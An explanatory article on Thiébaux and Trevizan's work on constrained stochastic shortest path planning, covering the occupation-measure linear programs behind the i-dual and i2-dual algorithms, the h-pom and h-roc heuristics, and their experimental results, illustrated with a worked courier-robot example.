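# Sylvie Thiébaux and Felipe Trevizan on constrained stochastic shortest path planning

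## Stating a decision problem with bounds on cost and risk

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing in advance the actions that will take a machine from its current state to a goal. Planning under uncertainty deals with actions that can have more than one outcome. Sylvie Thiébaux and Felipe Trevizan, computer scientists at the Australian National University, study a version of this problem in which several costs matter. Their planners minimise one cost, such as time, while keeping the expected amount of the others, such as fuel, delay or damage, within limits that the user sets.

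In *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2016), Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues gave the example of a drone on a search-and-rescue mission. The operator wants to miss as few targets as possible while keeping expected mission time, expected battery use and the probability of flying into a dangerous area within acceptable limits.

Thiébaux received her doctorate at Rennes in 1995 and holds posts in Canberra and Toulouse. She co-edits the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and, according to ANU School of Computing's *From Melbourne to Dublin* (2026), was president of the council of ICAPS, the leading conference on automated planning, from 2010 to 2012. According to ANU School of Computing's *Felipe Trevizan*, Trevizan wrote his 2013 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on what he called short-sighted planning. He then worked at NICTA, an Australian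 research centre where Thiébaux directed the Canberra laboratory. Two of their papers won the ICAPS best paper award, in 2016 and 2017. According to CSIRO's *Planning under uncertainty*, the winners were the 2016 paper above and *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning*.

### The projects and their stated aims

The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded a project titled "Mission Plans under Risk Bounds" from 2015 to 2018. It brought together Thiébaux and Trevizan, then at NICTA, and Brian Williams's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *HEROIC*, a set of project CVs by Thiébaux, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, lists the project's funding as €380,000 and Thiébaux as lead investigator. Her ANU page describes the project's subject as algorithms for building "risk-bounded mission plans" and lists the 2016 algorithm, i-dual, among its results. *Heuristic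 Search Planning with Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) acknowledges a grant from the same office. It extends the method to requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events.

A related paper by Williams, his student Pedro Santana and Thiébaux applied a risk bound to contingency plans. MIT News reported in February 2016 that their algorithm guarantees a risk of failure below a threshold the user sets.

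Thiébaux coordinated TUPLES, a three-year, €4.4 million European project on trustworthy planning and scheduling that began in October 2022. ANITI, the Toulouse institute that led the project, wrote in its launch announcement, *TUPLES*, that industry does not trust current planners enough to adopt them widely. Planners that reason from an explicit model are too inefficient and adapt poorly to situations nobody modelled, while those that learn from data lack transparency, robustness and safety guarantees.

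The project used "safety" in a fairly technical sense. The progress report in *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, on CORDIS, the European Union's portal for research results, covers learned models that are "provably compliant with a user-defined property" and tests that search for unsafe behaviour in a policy. Later results listed on CORDIS include two algorithms that verify the safety of learned policies over many steps, and a flight-diversion demonstrator that explains conflicts between fuel, time, cost and safety. Most of this lies outside the constrained problems that Thiébaux and Trevizan study together, though the flight-diversion case has the same competing aims.

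Thiébaux has made few statements of her own on risk. In *Trustworthiness of AI in Planning and Scheduling* (2025), Gordini, Pozzi and colleagues, including Thiébaux, warn that data-driven and hybrid planners can be less robust under uncertainty and less predictable in unexpected conditions. Her ANU page also lists a project that brings together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to work towards "a more ethical future for AI and Machine Learning". This is probably the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, which the ANU School of Philosophy announced in almost the same words. In the 2026 ANU article, her colleague and former doctoral student Charles Gretton, not Thiébaux, calls for machines that deliberate "in a safe and trustworthy way". Trevizan's staff profile covers only his research interests. All of this concerns the dependability of planning software and does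 not amount to a position on AI alignment.

### States, actions and policies

The basic model is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, a finite set of actions A, a transition function P, and a cost function C. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s, a) is the cost of taking a in s.

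A solution is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy chooses at random, taking action a in state s with probability π(s, a). An optimal policy for an SSP reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost, and at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

The following example, constructed for illustration, puts numbers on these terms. A courier robot must take a parcel from a start to a goal, and it has three actions at the start:

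- **Bridge** takes 2 minutes. With probability 0.5 the robot reaches the goal; otherwise it is back at the start. Each try damages the cargo with probability 0.05, whether or not the crossing succeeds.
- **Detour** takes 4 minutes and leads to a gate, from which a 6-minute road runs to the goal. Neither stretch causes damage.
- **Ridge** takes 12 minutes and leads into a large unexplored region.

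If only time matters, the robot should always take the bridge. Let V be the expected time from the start under that policy. Each try takes 2 minutes and, with probability 0.5, leaves the robot facing the same problem again, so V = 2 + 0.5V. This gives V = 4 minutes, or two tries on average. The detour takes 10 minutes, and any plan that begins with the ridge takes at least 12.

This calculation is an instance of the Bellman equations, which define the lowest expected cost V*(s) from every state at once:

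V*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ], with V*(s) = 0 at the goal.

Two tries at the bridge also mean 0.10 expected incidents of damage. Suppose the parcel's owner accepts at most 0.04. Using only the bridge exceeds that limit, while the detour is slow and uses none of the allowance. The SSP as defined so far has no way to include the limit on damage.

### Weighting, bounding or listing the trade-offs

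The simplest repair is to add the costs together, counting one incident of damage as w minutes. Always taking the bridge then costs 4 + 0.10w, and always taking the detour costs 10. If w is below 60, the planner always picks the bridge, which causes two and a half times as much damage as the owner's limit allows, and if w is above 60, it always picks the detour. At exactly 60, both policies and every random mixture of them tie at 10, so no choice of weight singles out the fastest policy that respects the limit.

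A more practical objection is that someone has to choose the figure of 60. Geißer, Haslum and colleagues, including Thiébaux and Trevizan, observe that practical planning problems commonly have objectives that are "difficult to weight a priori". An owner may know how much damage is tolerable without knowing how many minutes an incident is worth.

Bounds let the owner state a limit they already know. A constrained SSP (C-SSP) replaces the single cost with a primary cost C₀ and secondary costs C₁ to Cₖ, and gives the secondary costs upper bounds u₁ to uₖ. A policy is feasible if its expected secondary costs all stay within their bounds, and the best policy is the feasible one with the lowest expected primary cost. The costs can be in different units, such as minutes, joules and dollars, because nobody has to convert one into another. The bounds apply to the average over runs, so a single run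 may exceed them. They also restrict policies rather than states or actions, so the courier may still use the bridge, but not too often.

The remaining option is to compute all the worthwhile trade-offs first and choose among them later. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023) do this in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, for users who cannot weigh their objectives in advance. One policy dominates another if it is no worse on any cost, and the planner returns a set of policies that do not dominate each other. Even a tiny problem can have infinitely many such policies. In their example, an agent has two actions, each of which reaches a goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The first action adds one unit to the first cost, and the second adds one unit to the second cost. The two deterministic policies therefore have expected costs [2,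 0] and [0, 2]. Choosing the second action with probability t gives [2 − 2t, 2t], and no mixture dominates another. Chen and colleagues therefore store only the two deterministic policies and use the line between their expected costs to represent the mixtures.

The courier's trade-offs form such a line as well. It runs from 4 minutes with 0.10 damage to 10 minutes with none, and along it

expected minutes = 10 − 60 × expected damage.

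A weight corresponds to a slope, so only w = 60, which matches the slope of the line, gave an interesting result. A bound picks a point on the line, and at 0.04 damage the formula gives 7.6 minutes. Listing shows the owner the whole line, including that another 0.01 of damage would save 0.6 minutes.

That last piece of information is useful, and a planner that returns only the bounded optimum doesn't provide it. A bound is also a crude way to express a preference. A bound of 0.04 treats 0.039 as no better than 0.04 and rules out 0.041, and if no policy meets all the bounds, the problem has no solution. The argument for bounds is computational. Multi-objective algorithms can solve C-SSPs, but Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, call them much less efficient for this purpose because they track an entire set of policies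 when the user needs only one. Bounds seem the natural choice when a limit already exists, such as a battery's capacity or a safety rule, but when the limit is negotiable, the full set of policies is worth the extra computation.

### Occupation measures and the linear program

To find the best policy within the bounds, Trevizan and colleagues have the planner solve for the occupation measure x(s, a) instead of the remaining cost from each state. x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s before the run ends. If the courier always takes the bridge, x(start, bridge) is 2 and every other entry is 0.

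Each expected cost is then the sum, over all actions, of the expected number of uses of the action times the cost of one use. The same occupation measure can be used to calculate all the expected costs.

Not every set of numbers describes a possible policy, though. The robot has to enter a state as often as it leaves it, with allowances for the start and the goal. Write out(s) for the expected number of departures from s, which is the sum of x(s, a) over the actions available there. Write in(s) for the expected number of arrivals, which is the sum of x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′) over all states s′ and actions a′. The C-SSP then becomes a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints:

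| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective: expected primary cost | minimise Σ x(s, a) · C₀(s, a) |
| No negative counts | x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action |
| Flow conservation | out(s) − in(s) = 0 for every state other than the start and the goals |
| One unit enters at the start | out(s₀) − in(s₀) = 1 |
| One unit leaves at the goal | Σ in(g) = 1, summed over the goal states g |
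| Bounds on secondary costs | Σ x(s, a) · Cⱼ(s, a) ≤ uⱼ for each j from 1 to k |

One can picture a unit of water that enters at the start, splits according to the policy and the luck of the actions, perhaps circles back, and drains away at the goal. From the optimal x the planner reads off the policy as

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / out(s),

the share of visits to s on which the policy takes a. States that the policy never visits need no instruction. For problems in which the robot can get stuck for good, Trevizan and colleagues add a variable for flow that drains away at dead ends, at a penalty.

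Most of this predates their work. The LP over occupation measures goes back to François d'Epenoux in 1963. They cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, the wider family that includes C-SSPs, for the fact that an optimal policy may have to be stochastic. They cite Dmitri Dolgov and Edmund Durfee (2005) for the result that finding an optimal policy, whether stochastic or deterministic, takes only polynomial time.

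The courier's program is small enough to solve by hand. Ignoring the ridge at first, let b be the expected number of bridge tries and d the expected number of detours. Half of the bridge tries return to the start, so the balance there is b + d − 0.5b = 1, or d = 1 − 0.5b. The robot takes the road from the gate as often as it takes the detour, so expected time is 2b + 10d = 10 − 3b. This falls as b rises, so b should be as large as the damage bound allows. The bound 0.05b ≤ 0.04 gives b = 0.8, so d = 0.6 and the expected time is 7.6 minutes. Using the ridge cannot improve on this, because it takes at least 12 minutes, while the detour takes 10 and causes no damage.

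The robot leaves the start 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times on average, so it should pick the bridge with probability 0.8/1.4 = 4/7 on each visit.

| Policy at the start | Bridge tries | Detours | Expected minutes | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bridge | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Always detour | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge with probability 4/7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.04 |

No deterministic rule can do as well, even if the robot is allowed to count its tries. If the rule starts with the bridge, the first attempt alone incurs 0.05 expected damage, which is over the limit, and if it starts with any other move, the robot needs at least 10 minutes. The robot can reach the damage limit exactly only by taking the bridge on some runs and not on others, which saves 2.4 minutes on average.

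Because of the LP's structure, an optimal policy may need more than one action in a state when there are bounds, but not without them. An LP with a solution always has one with no more non-zero variables than independent constraints. An ordinary SSP has one balance equation for each state visited, so one action per state is enough. Each bound adds a constraint, so the policy may use one extra action in some state. The courier visits two states before the goal, has one bound, and uses three actions.

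Schmalz and Trevizan also describe any stochastic policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. The courier could toss a single weighted coin before setting out, commit to the bridge with probability 0.4 and to the detour otherwise, and get the same averages. (The probability is 0.4 rather than 4/7 because a courier committed to the bridge chooses it again each time it comes back.) In their example, a commuter wants to get to work quickly, with bounds of 15 on expected price and 10 on expected effort. The only optimal policy is to run half the time and take a taxi half the time, which meets both bounds exactly. Running every day would violate at least one bound, and so would taking a taxi every day.

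### Why the value-function form is harder

Most planners for ordinary SSPs work with value functions, the costs still to come that appear in the Bellman equations. With bounds, the obvious extension is to keep one value function Vⱼ for each cost. All of them must describe the same policy, however, and since that policy may be random, its probabilities become variables too. Trevizan and colleagues write the resulting constraints as

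Vⱼ(s) ≤ Σₐ π(s, a) · [ Cⱼ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vⱼ(s′) ].

Here π multiplies Vⱼ, and both are unknown, so the constraints are bilinear. The set of solutions they allow is not convex, which means a point halfway between two valid solutions may be invalid.

The courier example shows how this happens. Let p be the probability that the robot picks the bridge rather than the detour at each visit, and let D be the expected damage from the start. The constraint is D ≤ p · (0.05 + 0.5D). Always taking the detour (p = 0, D = 0) satisfies it, and so does always taking the bridge (p = 1, D = 0.10). The midpoint of these two solutions (p = 0.5, D = 0.05) violates it, since the right-hand side is only 0.0375. A robot that picks the bridge half the time also returns to the start less often, so its expected damage is less than half that of a robot that always takes the bridge.

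Averaging occupation measures avoids this problem. For example, the average of 2 bridge tries with no detour and 1 detour with no bridge tries is b = 1, d = 0.5. This pair balances at the start and corresponds to an actual policy, which takes the bridge two times out of three. Every average of valid solutions is valid, so an LP solver can reliably find the best solution. Trevizan and colleagues judge the bilinear version intractable in "all but the smallest" cases.

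The obstacle comes from treating the policy as a variable, and there is a way around it. Schmalz and Trevizan use a single value function for a weighted sum of the costs and let the program choose the weights λⱼ:

maximise V(s₀) − Σ λⱼ · uⱼ, subject to V(s) ≤ C₀(s, a) + Σ λⱼ · Cⱼ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every non-goal state and action, with V = 0 at the goal and λⱼ ≥ 0.

The program is linear again because no unknown multiplies another. For the courier, the best weight is 60, which gives a V(start) of 10. Subtracting 60 × 0.04 leaves 7.6, the optimum found above. Weighting is therefore useful in a bounded problem, provided that the bound sets the weight. The bridge and the detour still tie at a weight of 60, so the planner needs a further step to find the right mixture of the two.

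The LP over occupation measures also has a drawback, its size. It can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but Chen and colleagues note that this number grows exponentially with the length of a problem's description. The courier's full LP has a variable for every action in every state beyond the ridge, even though no optimal run goes there. The i-dual algorithm avoids much of that work by building the LP piece by piece.

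## Finding the best policy without examining every state

The full LP soon becomes too large to solve, as the 2016 experiments by Trevizan and colleagues show. In one test, a vehicle searches a four-by-four grid for a survivor, and some cells may or may not contain one. The state has to record what the vehicle has found in each of these uncertain cells. Solving the full LP took about 2 seconds when a quarter of the cells were uncertain and about 10 minutes when half were. With three quarters uncertain, the solver finished none of the instances.

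The failures included instances with a known survivor in the next cell. An optimal policy for those instances covers only a few hundred states, but the full LP has to include every state the vehicle could reach.

Planners for ordinary SSPs avoid this waste with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state, which lets them ignore states whose estimated cost is too high. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true lowest expected cost. In bounded problems, the unknowns of the LP are counts of actions, so a heuristic for them would have to be a lower bound on how often an optimal policy takes an action. Trevizan and colleagues knew of no general way to compute a useful bound of this kind. Their algorithm, i-dual, keeps the counts as unknowns and uses ordinary cost estimates at the edge of the explored region.

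### The search, step by step

A fringe state is a state the search has reached but whose actions it has not yet examined. At first the only fringe state is the start. i-dual then repeats four steps:

1. Expand every fringe state that the current policy can reach. This adds all of the state's actions to the problem, and any new states they lead to become fringe states.
2. Treat each remaining fringe state as a temporary goal. A run that arrives there ends, at a one-off charge equal to the heuristic estimate, for the primary cost and for each secondary cost.
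3. Solve the LP for this partial problem.
4. Look for fringe states that receive flow. If there are any, return to step 1 and expand them. If there are none, read off the policy and stop.

The flow constraints are the same as before, except that flow may also drain away at the temporary goals. If f stands for a fringe state and Hⱼ(f) for the estimate of cost j from there, the objective becomes

minimise Σ x(s, a) · C₀(s, a) + Σ in(f) · H₀(f),

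and each bound becomes

Σ x(s, a) · Cⱼ(s, a) + Σ in(f) · Hⱼ(f) ≤ uⱼ.

The estimates are easy to obtain because removing the bounds and all but one cost turns a C-SSP into an ordinary SSP, and any admissible heuristic for that SSP is also admissible for that cost in the C-SSP. Trevizan had already used temporary goals in 2012, with Manuela Veloso, for unconstrained problems in which the agent plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again.

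For the courier, expanding the start produces two fringe states, the gate and the first state beyond the ridge. Suppose the heuristics give 3 minutes from the gate, 5 minutes from beyond the ridge, and no damage from either. A detour then appears to take 4 + 3 = 7 minutes and the ridge 12 + 5 = 17. With b, d and r for the expected numbers of bridge tries, detours and ridge climbs, the first LP is

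minimise 2b + 7d + 17r, subject to 0.5b + d + r = 1 and 0.05b ≤ 0.04.

The solution is b = 0.8, d = 0.6 and r = 0, with a value of 5.8 minutes. The gate receives 0.6 units of flow and the ridge none, so i-dual expands only the gate. This reveals the 6-minute road, and a detour now takes 10 minutes instead of 7. The second LP has the same solution for b, d and r, but its value is 7.6 minutes. All the flow now ends at the real goal, so the search stops.

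i-dual has created only one state beyond the ridge and examined none of its actions, so the region could contain a million states without making any difference.

### Why the result is optimal

Any policy that meets the bounds in the full problem can be shortened by ending each run at the first fringe state it reaches. If the heuristics are admissible, the heuristic estimate added at that state is no higher than the expected cost of the rest of the run. This holds for every cost, so the shortened policy meets the bounds of the partial LP, and its expected primary cost is no higher than before. The optimum of each partial LP is therefore a lower bound on the true optimum, as 5.8 is on 7.6.

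When no flow ends at a fringe state, the LP's value is the expected cost of an actual policy and contains no estimates. Because this value is also a lower bound on the optimal cost, the policy must be optimal. The search always reaches this point if a solution exists, because every round expands at least one state and the number of states is finite.

By the same argument, if a partial LP has no solution under admissible estimates, neither does the full problem, so the planner can stop early. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan tested this on a three-block problem with bounds that no policy could meet. They used a descendant of i-dual that looks for deterministic policies, and it established within a second that there was no solution. A rival planner had gone through 3,000 policies when it reached its 30-minute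 limit.

### A relative of A*, or a growing linear program

Trevizan and colleagues compare i-dual to A*, the standard search algorithm for shortest paths when actions have certain outcomes. For each state on its frontier, A* adds the cost of reaching it to the estimated remaining cost, then expands the state with the lowest sum. The 7 minutes through the gate and the 17 over the ridge are such sums. In a C-SSP, though, actions can lead back to earlier states, so the cost of reaching a state depends on the whole policy, and i-dual uses the LP to calculate it. A policy can also branch, so one round may expand several fringe states. The bounds also affect which states receive flow. The courier's fastest route is the bridge, at 4 minutes, and the gate receives flow only because the damage limit rules out using the bridge every time.

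In operations research, i-dual is a column and row generation method. An LP can be written as a table with a column for each variable and a row for each constraint. The courier's first LP has three columns, one for each action at the start, and expanding the gate adds a column for the road and a row for the gate's balance equation. Treating expansion this way lets i-dual keep a single LP in memory, add to it, and start each new solve from the previous solution.

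Schmalz and Trevizan (2026) explain in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that leaving out variables and leaving out constraints shift an LP's optimum in opposite directions, so the value of a partial LP of this sort may in general be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true optimum. In i-dual, it is a lower bound because the charges at the fringe are admissible.

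i-dual adds every action of a state it expands, including ones that already look hopeless, such as the ridge. It might be able to skip some of these, as Schmalz and Trevizan's planner does for ordinary SSPs. Their planner adds an action only when it could help according to the current cost estimates, and on many problems it considers only 40% of the actions that an otherwise similar planner does.

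### What a wrong estimate does

Optimality is guaranteed only if the estimates are admissible. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that a damage-free 8-minute route leads from beyond the ridge to the goal, so that going over the ridge really takes 20 minutes. The optimum is still 7.6.

| Estimate at the gate | Estimate beyond the ridge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, no damage | 5 minutes, no damage | 7.6 minutes, optimal |
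| 20 minutes, no damage | 5 minutes, no damage | 13.6 minutes |
| 3 minutes, 0.10 damage | 5 minutes, no damage | 13.6 minutes |
| 3 minutes, 0.05 damage | 5 minutes, 0.05 damage | "no solution" |

In the second row, the primary heuristic is too high. A detour appears to take 24 minutes, so i-dual explores the ridge, finds that it takes 20, and stops without expanding the gate. An overestimate does harm only if it keeps the search from expanding a state it needs. If the estimate at the gate had been 10 minutes, the detour would still have looked better than the ridge, and i-dual would have expanded the gate and found the true time. As long as the secondary heuristics are admissible, i-dual finds a policy whenever one exists, though possibly not the best one.

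Errors in a secondary heuristic are more serious. In the third row, the detour seems to cause as much damage as the bridge and takes longer, so the search again skips the gate. In the last row, the detour alone appears to cause 0.05 expected damage, and any use of the bridge adds to that. Every route therefore appears to break the limit, and the first LP is infeasible. i-dual would wrongly report that no policy meets the limit.

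Whatever heuristic i-dual uses, none of these errors can make it return a policy that breaks the bounds. It returns a policy only when no flow enters a fringe state, and at that point the bounds apply to actual expected costs rather than estimates. However, an answer of "no solution" is reliable only if the secondary heuristics were admissible.

### The 2016 experiments

Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full LP on three kinds of problem, with 30 runs per problem and limits of 30 minutes of processor time and 4 GB of memory:

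- In search and rescue, the vehicle has to bring one survivor to safety as fast as possible within a bound on expected fuel.
- In the elevator problems, the planner minimises elevator movements in a 20-storey building, with bounds on each passenger's expected waiting and travel times.
- In exploding blocks world, the planner rearranges blocks that may blow up whatever is underneath them, with a bound on the expected number of blocks destroyed.

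The estimates came from heuristics that ignore probabilities, a weakness that Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum (2017) set out to remedy in *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning*. Two of these heuristics, lm-cut and h-max, are admissible. A third, h-add, is inadmissible because it adds up the costs of separate subgoals and so can count shared work twice.

The table compares the full LP with i-dual using lm-cut for the primary cost and h-max for the other costs. Each time is an average over the runs that finished, which is all 30 unless the table gives another number.

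| Problem | States, full LP | Seconds, full LP | States, i-dual | Seconds, i-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks p01 | 342,650 | 849 | 3,466 | 9.7 |
| Blocks p02 | 359,343 | 1,603 (14 runs) | 19,730 | 865 |
| Rescue, 4 × 4 grid, half uncertain, survivor 4 cells away | 102,928 | 623 | 4,129 | 220 |
| One elevator, 2 people waiting, 2 still to call | 5,317 | 1.7 | 1,255 | 92 |
| Two elevators, 2 people waiting, 1 still to call | 117,819 | 375 | 9,240 | 682 (13 runs) |

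The abstract reports improvements of "up to two orders of magnitude", and the p01 results come close, with 88 times the speed and about a hundredth of the states. The text of the paper makes the same claim for p02, but the table does not support it, as the gain in average time was less than twofold. That comparison is a little unfair to i-dual, because the 16 runs that the full LP failed to finish are left out of its average. Counting each of them at the 30-minute limit still leaves the ratio just below two, although it might have been higher without the limit.

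On p02, i-dual examined about six times as many states as on p01 but took 89 times as long, and it spent 97.5% of that time solving LPs. The heuristics determine which states enter the LP but don't guide the solver as it solves the LP. Schmalz and Trevizan also describe this limitation. When they ran i-dual on p02 again in 2025, it still took 733 seconds, while their newer algorithm, CARL, took 19.

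i-dual did extend the range of problems that a planner could solve at all. The full LP solved no blocks problem with more than five blocks, while i-dual with admissible heuristics solved six of the seven larger ones. The number of blocks was a poor guide to difficulty. One six-block problem took 1,466 seconds and the seven-block problem took 2.3. In search and rescue, i-dual solved every instance with a survivor one or two cells away in about a second or less, including those on which the full LP failed. With the survivor four cells away and three quarters of the cells uncertain, it solved only 7 of 30 on the smaller grid. The average time reported for those seven is 2,292 seconds, which is over the stated limit of 1,800, so the limit cannot have applied to every run.

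On the elevator problems, the full LP outperformed every admissible version of i-dual. With one elevator there are fewer than 40,000 reachable states, few enough to write down the whole program and solve it once. On the one-elevator problem in the table, i-dual explored about a quarter of the states but spent 95% of its time computing heuristics, mostly lm-cut, which is slow to compute. Using h-max for every cost reduced that time, but h-max guides the search less well. With two elevators, one hidden passenger and two waiting, h-max took only about 2% of the running time, yet i-dual ran out of time on four instances that it solved with lm-cut.

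With h-add, i-dual solved some problems with three elevators, which neither the full LP nor i-dual with any admissible heuristic solved. In the largest two-elevator problems for which Trevizan and colleagues could count the states, it examined about 5,000 out of 800,000. h-add supplied only the primary estimates in those runs, and the secondary estimates were zero, so i-dual could not wrongly rule out a solution. It could still return a policy with more elevator movements than necessary. Trevizan and colleagues did not report the costs of the policies that i-dual found, so the number of extra movements is unknown.

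## Estimating the costs still to come and choosing an algorithm

The admissible heuristics in the 2016 experiments, lm-cut and h-max, both start from the all-outcomes determinisation, a simplified problem in which the planner may choose each action's outcome. For the courier, crossing the bridge becomes two 2-minute actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. One successful crossing is enough, so the estimate from the start is 2 minutes, half the true 4. If real crossings succeeded only once in a hundred tries, the estimate would still be 2 minutes, even though the fastest policy would be the 10-minute detour.

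These heuristics also estimate each cost independently of the others. From the starting point, they estimate 2 minutes and no damage, combining the time of a lucky crossing with the safety of the detour. In 2017, Trevizan and colleagues introduced two heuristics that correct both faults. Each is a small LP whose unknowns are expected action counts.

### Two heuristics that keep the probabilities

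Planners usually describe a state by the values of several variables, such as the robot's position, its battery level and whether it carries a key. Twenty variables with 5 values each have only 100 values in total, but they make about 95 trillion states. The projection occupation measure heuristic, h-pom, works with the values instead of the states. It sets up a flow LP for each variable that ignores the rest of the state, then links these LPs by requiring each action to have the same expected number of uses in all of them. Its estimate is the lowest cost that satisfies all the constraints together.

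The courier's only variable is its position, so the projection is the whole problem and h-pom gives the exact 4 minutes. Computing it, however, takes as much work as solving the full LP. With more variables, h-pom's LP is far smaller than the full one, but its value may be too low because the projections only have to match in how often the robot uses each action, not when.

Suppose the road from the gate requires a key, which the robot can fetch at the start in 3 minutes. The detour then takes 13 minutes. In the projection onto the key, driving the road is a loop, since the robot has the key before and after. Inflow and outflow on a loop always balance, so a solution to the LP can include driving the road without fetching the key, and h-pom still estimates the detour at 10 minutes.

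The regrouped operator-counting heuristic, h-roc, does without projections. It counts how often each outcome of each action occurs and requires the net changes to add up. For example, the robot must arrive at the goal once, and it cannot leave the gate more often than it gets there. An older heuristic, h-net, has only these constraints, and it again gives 2 minutes for the courier, with one success and no failures. h-roc adds the condition that the outcomes of an action occur in proportion to their probabilities. If y(a, e) is the expected number of times that action a has outcome e, then for any two outcomes of a

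P(e₁) · y(a, e₂) = P(e₂) · y(a, e₁).

The bridge's two outcomes are equally likely, so one successful crossing comes with one failed crossing, and the estimate rises to 4 minutes.

Both heuristics are admissible because every policy's expected counts satisfy the constraints in their LPs. Each LP may also allow counts that no policy can produce, so its minimum can be lower than the best policy's cost but never higher. Trevizan and colleagues proved that h-roc never exceeds h-pom.

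### Adding the bounds

A bound on a secondary cost is one more linear constraint on the counts. For the courier, the constraint added to h-roc is that 0.05 times the number of crossings is at most 0.04. This allows 0.4 successes and 0.4 failures, so the other 0.6 arrivals must come from detours. The estimate becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 minutes, which is the true optimum. The constrained version of h-pom gives the same estimate, as it must with a single variable. If the road requires the key, both estimates are still 7.6 minutes, but the best policy takes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 13 = 9.4 minutes.

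I-dual computes these estimates separately at each fringe state, with each bound available in full. Trevizan and colleagues note that subtracting the costs the policy has already incurred would give a tighter estimate. Using the full bound can also make the estimate too high, because the bound applies only to the average over all runs.

Suppose the courier has a parcel to deliver on only 40% of days. Always taking the bridge then causes an average of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 damage per day, which is within the limit, and each delivery takes 4 minutes. A constrained heuristic that allows only 0.04 damage for the delivery itself gives an estimate of 7.6 minutes, which is too high. The published proof of admissibility compares the estimate with the best cost of a problem that starts at the state in question, but i-dual requires a lower bound on the overall policy's cost from that state. With these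 heuristics, i-dual can therefore miss the best policy.

### One program for policy and estimate

The 2017 algorithm i2-dual avoids this difficulty by combining the LP of i-dual with that of h-pom. Where i-dual adds a fixed charge for flow that reaches a fringe state, i2-dual passes the flow on into the projections. If 0.6 units arrive at fringe states where the position is "gate", the projection onto position starts with 0.6 units at "gate", and the same happens for every other variable. Each bound then covers both parts of the problem:

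Σ x(s, a) · Cⱼ(a) + Σ xᵛ(d, a) · Cⱼ(a) ≤ uⱼ.

The first sum runs over the explored states. In the second, xᵛ(d, a) is the expected number of times action a is used while variable v has the value d. Here v can be any variable, because all projections give the same totals.

Solving the LP thus determines both how to act in the explored region and how much of each allowance to keep for the rest. With a parcel on 40% of days, only 0.4 units of flow enter the projection. The limit allows 0.8 bridge tries, as many as those deliveries need, and the estimate is the correct 4 minutes per delivery. In the original problem, the first LP after expanding the start already has the value 7.6, although i2-dual must still expand the gate before it can return a policy. All fringe states share one set of projections, so the planner no longer solves a separate LP for each.

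h-roc cannot replace h-pom here. Its counts do not record the state in which an action takes place, so the starting state would have to become an unknown, and the program would need integer variables.

### The 2017 experiments

Trevizan and colleagues compared h-roc with h-net on ordinary SSPs to measure the value of probabilities alone. Planners ran 2 to 56 times faster with h-roc than with h-net in a blocks world with unreliable actions. The speedup was 1.1 to 14 times in parc printer, which models a modular printer where sheets can jam, and 1.3 to 10 times in triangle tireworld, where a car may get stuck with a flat tyre.

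Exploding blocks world showed no significant difference. The main difficulty there is detecting dead ends early. Probabilities do not help with that, because a state is a dead end exactly when it is a dead end in the determinisation. h-max detects many of these dead ends, and adding it to h-roc as a dead-end detector made h-roc perform about as well as h-max.

h-pom and h-roc returned the same values on the problems tested, but planners with h-roc ran up to 46 times faster because its LP is smaller.

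The constrained test used four sheets and three printer components that each jammed with probability 0.1. One bound limited the expected number of jams, and another limited the use of a reliable finishing component. The table shows how many of 30 runs were solved with at most one use of that component.

| Limit on expected jams | i-dual, h-roc | i-dual, constrained h-roc | i-dual, constrained h-pom | i2-dual |
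|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The tightest limit was the easiest for i-dual, probably because it rules out most uses of the unreliable components. With a limit of 0.1, i-dual needed a heuristic that includes the bounds, and with 0.2 only i2-dual succeeded. In search and rescue, including the bounds in the heuristic made little difference. i2-dual had the best coverage there too, but on the hardest setting it solved only 6 of 30 instances, compared with 2 for the best version of i-dual.

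### Whether the two heuristics are the same

Trevizan and colleagues found no problem on which h-pom and h-roc differ, but they could prove the two equal only for problems where every action that changes a variable requires that variable to have a particular value beforehand.

Later work on cost partitioning explains what h-pom computes. Cost partitioning splits each action's cost into shares, one per projection, and adds up the lowest costs of the projections. The sum is admissible if the shares of each action add up to no more than its cost. Klößner, Pommerening and colleagues proved in *Cost Partitioning Heuristics for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2022) that h-pom finds the best split over single variables among those that create no loops of negative cost. They also proved that h-roc equals h-pom when each action's precondition and outcomes mention the same variables, which is essentially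 the case already known in 2017. In 2023, Klößner, Seipp and Steinmetz still described the equality as a postulate in *Cartesian Abstractions and Saturated Cost Partitioning in Probabilistic Planning*.

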